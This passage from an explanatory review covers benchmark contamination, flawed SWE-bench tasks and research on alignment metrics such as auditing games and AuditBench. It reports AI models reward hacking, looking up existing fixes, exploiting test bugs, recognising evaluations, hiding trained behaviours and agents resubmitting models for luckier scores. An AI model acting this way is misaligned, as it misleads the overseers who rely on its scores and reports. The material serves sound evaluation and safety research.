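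*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such leaks inflate scores, using a new set of problems modelled on GSM8k, the school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The study followed the example of the ImageNet replication. Annotators wrote new problems without help from language models, and the team kept 1,205 that matched the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. To compare difficulty, the team also had people solve problems under time pressure. They solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones.

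Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn arithmetic well enough to solve new problems even if test questions leaked into their training data. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

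Contamination had inflated scores, but even the models whose scores dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 percent but still solved more than half of the new test, about as many problems as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters.

Deliberate contamination can have a larger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small model on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples did better, averaging 61.2 percent, but used far more data.

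*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. If a prompt contains several solved examples and a question, a base model answers the question and then continues writing in the same format. The researchers let four models keep writing and looked for other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, that had not been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 80.1 percent of GSM8k and 96.3 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, including one problem's misspelling "examble".

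The researchers then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

This adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8k score from 91.2 to 17.2. Only 19.9 percent of the problems had no detected leak, and ERNIE solved about 86 percent of those, compared with about 92 percent of the leaked ones. Most of the 74-point drop therefore reflects how much of the test leaked, not how much the score was inflated. The 86 percent could be too high, since a model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably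 seen the rest. A new twin test would better measure the inflation. The two models at the bottom of the table show that developers can keep most test questions out of a model's training data, or at least keep the model from memorizing them.

### SWE-bench and its successor

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. The first version, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

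The best models solved 40 to 52 percent of these tasks in early 2025. A year later the top score was 80.9 percent, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an investigation of the slowdown, in which engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They judged that 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for features that a different issue had requested.

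That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass these without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be 83.6 percent, and the best models scored less than three points below that. The limit isn't strict, since a model may guess a function's name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of tasks were flawed, but its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

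Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them used information from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for certain tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

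In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken.

By the engineers' count, only 65.9 percent of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. About 9 of those points could come from tests that accept incomplete repairs. The other 5 must come from tasks with faults such as unstated requirements, where a model has to guess what the tests want or already know it. By the agents' lower count, about 4 points must come from such tasks. A pass rate above the share of sound tasks is a sign that the score no longer measures what it was meant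 to, and it can be detected without a second benchmark.

DeepSWE, one of the newer tests, uses 113 tasks written from scratch instead of old repairs. Epoch AI explains that it checks what the software does, not how the model wrote it. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that models scoring within 30 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 percent on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, a drop that either contamination or harder tasks could explain.

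Familiarity with DeepSWE may already be raising models' scores on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes MaxxBench, a benchmark that makes small changes to 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The same researchers found that in 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the requirements may be guessable. However, in an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following such a requirement after they changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain by guessing.

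### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass its tests without gaming them and still be bad. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know who had written each patch. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these, so METR counted that rate as a perfect score.

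On that scale, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 points below the pass rate on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some were only badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Unlike human programmers, the models had a single attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

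The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting good work. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue on which the tests had done so. OpenAI's audit found many more such cases, but it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reported a similar result to METR's after strengthening the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, and the top five coding agents lost 14.6 points on average.

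METR also found signs that the gap between tests and maintainers was widening by about 10 points a year. But the trend was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant among models that were the best available at release.

### Models that find another way to pass

The failures so far mostly involve weak tests or leaked questions. A model that can run programs and search files can also pass in ways the test's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that someone has already fixed, so a model may be able to find the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of the model Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a coding software company. In 63 percent of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out.

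Finding an existing repair makes the score misleading because users mostly need repairs that nobody has written yet, although it is a sensible thing for a working programmer to do. The 63 percent figure depends on the judgement of the AI agent that did the auditing, and a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. The better evidence is that Opus's score fell sharply when Cursor closed off these sources. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about a stricter version of the benchmark, reports a drop of 21.5 points for another model, GLM-5.2.

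*ImpossibleBench* uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by exploiting the tests.

Cheating can also make a measurement nearly meaningless, as happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

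| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 percent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is probably too strict because it treats Sol as unable to do any task on which it cheated. Counting cheating as success is too lenient. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure.

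METR adds that the amount of cheating depends partly on the instructions and task wording, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, and said it would worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The detected rate of cheating is also a proxy, and training could lower it without reducing the cheating.

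### What changed after BLEU

Money is the most obvious difference from the BLEU era, but it is only part of the explanation. Research groups in 2006 also competed for grants, publications and sales, but they had far fewer ways to game the metric. A phrase-based translation system had about 15 weights and couldn't look up the reference translation, and its developers chose its training text from known collections.

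Developers removed one of these protections when they began training on all the public web text they could collect. That text includes test questions, answers and discussions of both, so contamination no longer requires a decision to cheat. The differences between the four base models suggest that avoiding it takes effort. Another protection was lost as models became more capable. An ImageNet classifier could only name a category, but a coding agent can take any action that its environment permits, and making it better at its work also makes it better at finding shortcuts.

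Developers also now train models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by automated tests, the method SWE-bench uses, so they optimize this kind of score directly. If such tests tend to check too little, training repeatedly rewards incomplete fixes before anyone runs the public benchmark. A new benchmark with the same weakness would not reveal the problem.

None of the studies separates these influences, and they probably strengthen one another. Translation researchers also had WMT's annual human ratings, which could show when a metric no longer matched human judgment. METR's study with maintainers is a similar check, but it was done only once and covered three projects.

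### Scores that still agree

Models that score well on one benchmark still tend to score well on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences between language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. If gaming had become the main source of high scores, the correlation between benchmarks should be much weaker, because a leaked answer to one test doesn't help on another.

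Correcting benchmarks also changes the broad order of models less than their scores. On MaxxBench, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both lost at least 13 points, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all of the top 30 agents, yet the previous top five stayed in the top eight, finishing fifth, first, eighth, third and sixth. ImageNet showed the same pattern. ERNIE's fall is the main exception here, and its size depends on how one counts leaked questions.

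Agreement between two benchmarks is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. ArenaHard agrees almost perfectly with Chatbot Arena, partly because it consists of requests from Chatbot Arena, and coding benchmarks that rely on automated tests can all reward the same shortcuts. Comparison with human judgement is a better check. For example, METR estimated time horizons twice from its maintainer study, once using the automated tests and once using the maintainers' decisions.

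| Model | Horizon by automated tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 8 |

These figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. Anthropic's weakest and strongest models were the same whether ranked by the tests or by the maintainers, and the maintainers' estimate quadrupled over the period, so the rising scores did reflect more useful patches. GPT-5 ranked second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers, who found its code quality much poorer. BLEU scores also disagreed with human judgments of the rule-based system Systran.

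When its test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied on agreement between measures. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to judge that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and METR's conclusion depends on Sol not having cheated in the same way on those benchmarks.

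## Whether alignment research can use weak metrics

Coding benchmarks are weak metrics, but people can at least state the goal, which is working software that a project's maintainers would accept. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, but researchers don't agree on what would count as progress. Some argue the field needs a metric to improve, even an imperfect one, while others think such a metric would make things worse.

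### A score for alignment auditing

In August 2025, Marks argued for using a numerical metric. Besides perplexity, he cites throughput and latency in work on speeding up AI systems, and average reward in standard environments in work on reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers in these areas agree that improving their metrics is probably progress, so they know what to do next.

Alignment researchers have nothing similar. Marks imagines a friend trying to pin down an alignment researcher's goal. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, isn't quite the goal. Stopping reward hacking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is closer, but the researcher sees these as test cases for a general solution. A method that fixed only one of them might or might not be progress. Marks thinks this vagueness is harmful. Newcomers don't know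 what to work on, and nobody can settle which lines of research are working, so the field relies on the opinions of a few senior people. A project gets about one bit of feedback, which is how well people receive the finished paper.

His candidate comes from alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals or bad habits in a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know the flaw try to find it. Human auditors can play each game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh every time. Anthropic therefore had agents play one game repeatedly with different sets of tools. A single agent found the flaw in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42 percent. Tools for searching the model's training data and inspecting its internal signals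 seemed to help most.

Marks therefore defines an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise agents' success rate on a standard set of games. A researcher who develops methods for comparing two versions of a model might now judge a method by whether its results look right. Under the proposal, they would give the method to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave in general.

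Marks claims only that this is the right kind of number. In 2025 there was one good game for open-ended audits, and the Anthropic team had both tuned and tested its agents on it. Building that game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though Marks guessed that another would take 1.5 to 3 months. Planted flaws may also differ from flaws that arise on their own. He therefore wants tests that use known failures of released models, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

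### Whether a bad metric is worse than none

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, rejects the aim. He argues that great science produces new concepts that can't be compared with earlier ones using the old measures. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the biological problems that Darwin's theory would solve. Ngo thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and he wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment instead of optimizing someone else's proxy. He regards the costs that Marks lists as signs of a healthy field. He thinks newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure, and that good researchers get plenty of feedback from their experiments without waiting for their colleagues' verdict.

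Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none. But he thinks Ngo's argument would count against proposing any concrete problem, measurable or not, and that Ngo hasn't said what is wrong with this one. Marks adds that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945.

The history of machine translation gives each of them some support. BLEU is older than neural translation, but BLEU scores still reflected the neural systems' advantage, so a metric can remain useful after a field changes its approach. But BLEU measured only the translations, and raising the scores did not help anyone understand how the neural systems worked, which is the kind of contribution Ngo thinks alignment research should make. BLEU's critics also suspected that it had led researchers to drop good ideas, which is the kind of harm Ngo fears.

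### Big jumps or small gains

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the agents matter less than the models they audit. He expects a given auditing method to succeed on a given flawed model either almost always or almost never. If so, building models that defeat every existing method, then finding methods that reliably expose them, matters much more than raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent. Capabilities research often combines many small gains, and progress on one benchmark usually carries over to others, but Roger expects auditing methods to perform very differently from one flawed model to the next. Marks replied that agents make the measurement repeatable and practical enough for one researcher to use during a project. He takes the continuous score more seriously than Roger does, though he said he might change his mind.

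In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks) provided a test. It used 56 versions of an open language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The models were then trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of them was right.

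| Tools given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri, a program that provokes bad behaviour in staged scenarios | 30.9% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it, in many variants | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
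| A helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

Each row covers 896 runs, so chance moves a rate by only about three points either way, far less than the 22-point gain in the last row. How the tools would rank on other behaviours is much less certain, because the metric covers only 14.

Roger had expected success rates near 0 or 100 percent, but some fell in between. The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17. With the Petri summaries, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. This fits Roger's view that no method works equally well on every flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which ignored them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise,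 or failed to draw the right conclusion. This supports Marks's choice to measure whole audits, although a stronger agent might have used the same tools well.

The scoring has a familiar loophole. The paper publicly describes all 14 behaviours, so an agent that had learned the list from its training data could name ten of them without investigating and be right on 71 percent of the models, a higher score than the best tool's.

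### Whether the test cases resemble the dangerous ones

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds Marks's proposal reasonable but doubts the test cases. Current models are bad at keeping a secret consistently, so an auditor can learn a lot by talking to them in many different ways. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the AI systems that worry him most. He also suspects some tools help AI auditors by saving them effort, and would help human auditors less because people can try harder. Marks confirmed that building good test cases had been "a huge pain".

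*AuditBench* supports the doubt about resemblance. With the best tool, agents succeeded on more than 80 percent of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Similarly, tools that read or alter internal signals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the weaker training, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. A tool's average score can thus come mostly from the easiest targets.

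### Proxy tasks in interpretability

The choice of metric has also changed in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Many researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into simpler parts, and judged them partly by approximation error, the difference between the original signal and the one rebuilt from those parts. But a low error doesn't show that the parts help with any safety problem. In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would judge its work by proxy tasks instead. These are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a long-term aim, such as detecting deception in future models.

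Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of one set of Anthropic's tests, but the researchers suspected that the model recognised the tests. When they used a simple tool to suppress the internal signal associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 percent, revealing misbehaviour that the ordinary test had missed.

Nanda's team advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own proxy tasks and drop those that stop tracking the aim, but nobody has a general way to tell when that has happened. Interpretability tools were among the most useful in the first auditing game in 2025, but in *AuditBench* in 2026 the best tools only changed how the agent prompted the model, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target. Different test models, agents or versions of the tools could explain this. A researcher who chose a direction from the first result alone might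 have chosen badly.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Other researchers measure safety with benchmarks, and many of those scores rise whenever models get better at anything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for 26 chat models in three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and rescale each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
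2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and use it as the capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation between the models.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, after arranging every safety score so that higher means safer.

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly probably measures little that they don't. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low.

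| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding of long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
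| GCG | resistance to automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | resistance to echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with general ability. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

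A metric's formula sometimes shows why it correlates with accuracy. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower is better. It equals the calibration error, which is the part that matters here, plus an average of p(1 − p), where p is accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across the language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for calibration error alone.

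In the post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) turned this into advice about what to work on. The title alludes to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods exploiting growing computing power eventually overtake clever ones that don't. If a safety property improves with scale, adamk and colleagues argue, capabilities researchers will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers should work on the properties that don't. They exclude diagnostic benchmarks, which only check whether a model has reached some threshold, and concentrate on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. They also want measurement to replace chains of intuitive argument about which problems matter, a view close to the opposite of Ngo's.

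The commenter shash42 objected that the correlations reflect the history of models more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety training would rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and may not persist, and called them a starting point.

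This objection limits the advice, since a correlation in 2024 is weak evidence about what scale will fix in 2028, but the finding about the metrics still holds. Agreement between coding benchmarks is reassuring because they are meant to measure the same ability. A safety benchmark that agrees equally well with a mathematics test doesn't show whether safety has improved more than ability alone would explain. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the safety method. However, Ren and colleagues report that they tend to follow such norms less once a benchmark becomes popular.

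### Automated researchers that raise safety scores

AI agents now run such experiments in bulk. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is that AI models help to develop their successors and alignment research has to keep up. Anthropic's agents had already outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that lowers a model's measured rate of failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

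The largest study came out in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied each to an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, and received a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

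closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and a monitoring model blocked any use of test data or answers from stronger models.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. All ten also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri audits found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

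The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 percent. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

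To check how useful the agents' score was, the team also ran Petri audits for two failures on methods from different places on the agents' leaderboard. Petri's judge grades behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
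| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The score could tell poor methods from decent ones but could hardly tell decent methods from the best, much as BLEU did with translation systems. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains flatten.

Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents optimized for a single benchmark on hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0 percent of it on a third. Three teams each optimized for one jailbreak benchmark and raised their score on it, but their average on the unseen measures barely changed. A single benchmark can also reward a model for refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

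The check on general ability was too coarse to catch moderate damage. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method passed because each drop was within its margin of error. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The true probability is higher because some cases share an untrained model, but the pattern still suggests that training did reduce instruction-following.

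The agents sometimes exploited the metric on purpose. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which is a form of regressional Goodhart. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, though no cheating attempt became a reported result.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Petri could no longer serve as an independent check because its score was the target in this trial, and Anthropic presumably also trains for much that Petri doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues studied only failures that have benchmarks, and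 they didn't test whether the gains last through later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Training on a test or holding it back

If developers have a good test for misalignment, they can train the model to pass it or keep it out of training and discard models that fail. Some alignment researchers favour holding tests back, because a model that has trained on a test may learn to pass without becoming aligned. Others reply that training on the test may also make more models aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how the two effects combine:

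odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

The table gives invented numbers for three cases.

| Policy | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Train on it, and training helps a lot | 50% | 100% | 90% | 53% |
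| Train on it, and training helps a little | 30% | 100% | 90% | 32% |

With these pass rates, training on the test is better only if it raises the share of aligned models from 20 percent to more than about 40 percent. Developers would struggle to tell whether it had, because the last two policies produce overall pass rates of 95 and 93 percent, so the test results look almost the same whether training helped a lot or a little.

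Holding the test back also has drawbacks. In the first row, 58 percent of models fail, so developers need about 2.4 training runs for each pass, and a large run costs far too much to repeat often. Retraining until one model passes also selects on the test. The failures are more useful as evidence about the training method, especially when they come from small, cheap runs. Chen and colleagues compromise by giving the agents scores on some benchmarks and hiding others.

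### Which protections carry over

The history of BLEU and ImageNet suggests that a weak metric does little harm under five conditions: the differences it measures are large, selection on it is slow, people check the results independently, there is no adversary, and people can see the failures.

Differences between alignment methods are often still large. The best auditing tool beat plain chat by 22 points, and the middling methods against hidden instructions achieved most of the available gain. If Roger is right that auditing methods tend to either fail or succeed completely, a crude score is enough to compare them. His objection to chasing small gains would then also be a reason to expect a weak metric to work for now.

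Agents can now produce and select methods quickly. ImageNet researchers took a decade to score thousands of models, and in that time other groups found out which designs worked elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods in runs of at most two days. Each run optimized only modestly, since picking the best of 150 methods supplies about seven bits of selection, but the next round can begin before anyone has used the winning method for real work.

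Alignment researchers mostly rely on other language models for outside checks. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in the Petri audits of the small models. People inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before the study began, whereas WMT's raters judged new translations every year. Human raters could also judge new model responses every year for sycophancy or invented facts. They would be less useful against a model that conceals its aims, because they would see only what it revealed.

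Alignment metrics can also face several adversaries at once. Ren and colleagues point out that companies want good publicity and researchers want grants, so both have reasons to present capability gains as safety. The automated researchers cheated occasionally. The model under test may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, which no translation system could do. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Petri's coding audits were easy to distinguish from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised its transcripts' score on a measure of realism from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the artificial setting had been making them behave better.

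Alignment problems differ most in how visible their failures are. Users notice flattery or a refusal to answer a harmless question, much as readers notice a garbled translation. Other failures stay hidden until they do damage. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviours, which will help with the failures it now knows about. Anthropic has also tried its audit on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work, but those three did not try to hide the sabotage. Planted flaws are the closest substitute for visible failures because the people who planted them know what the audit should find, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble flaws that arise unintentionally.
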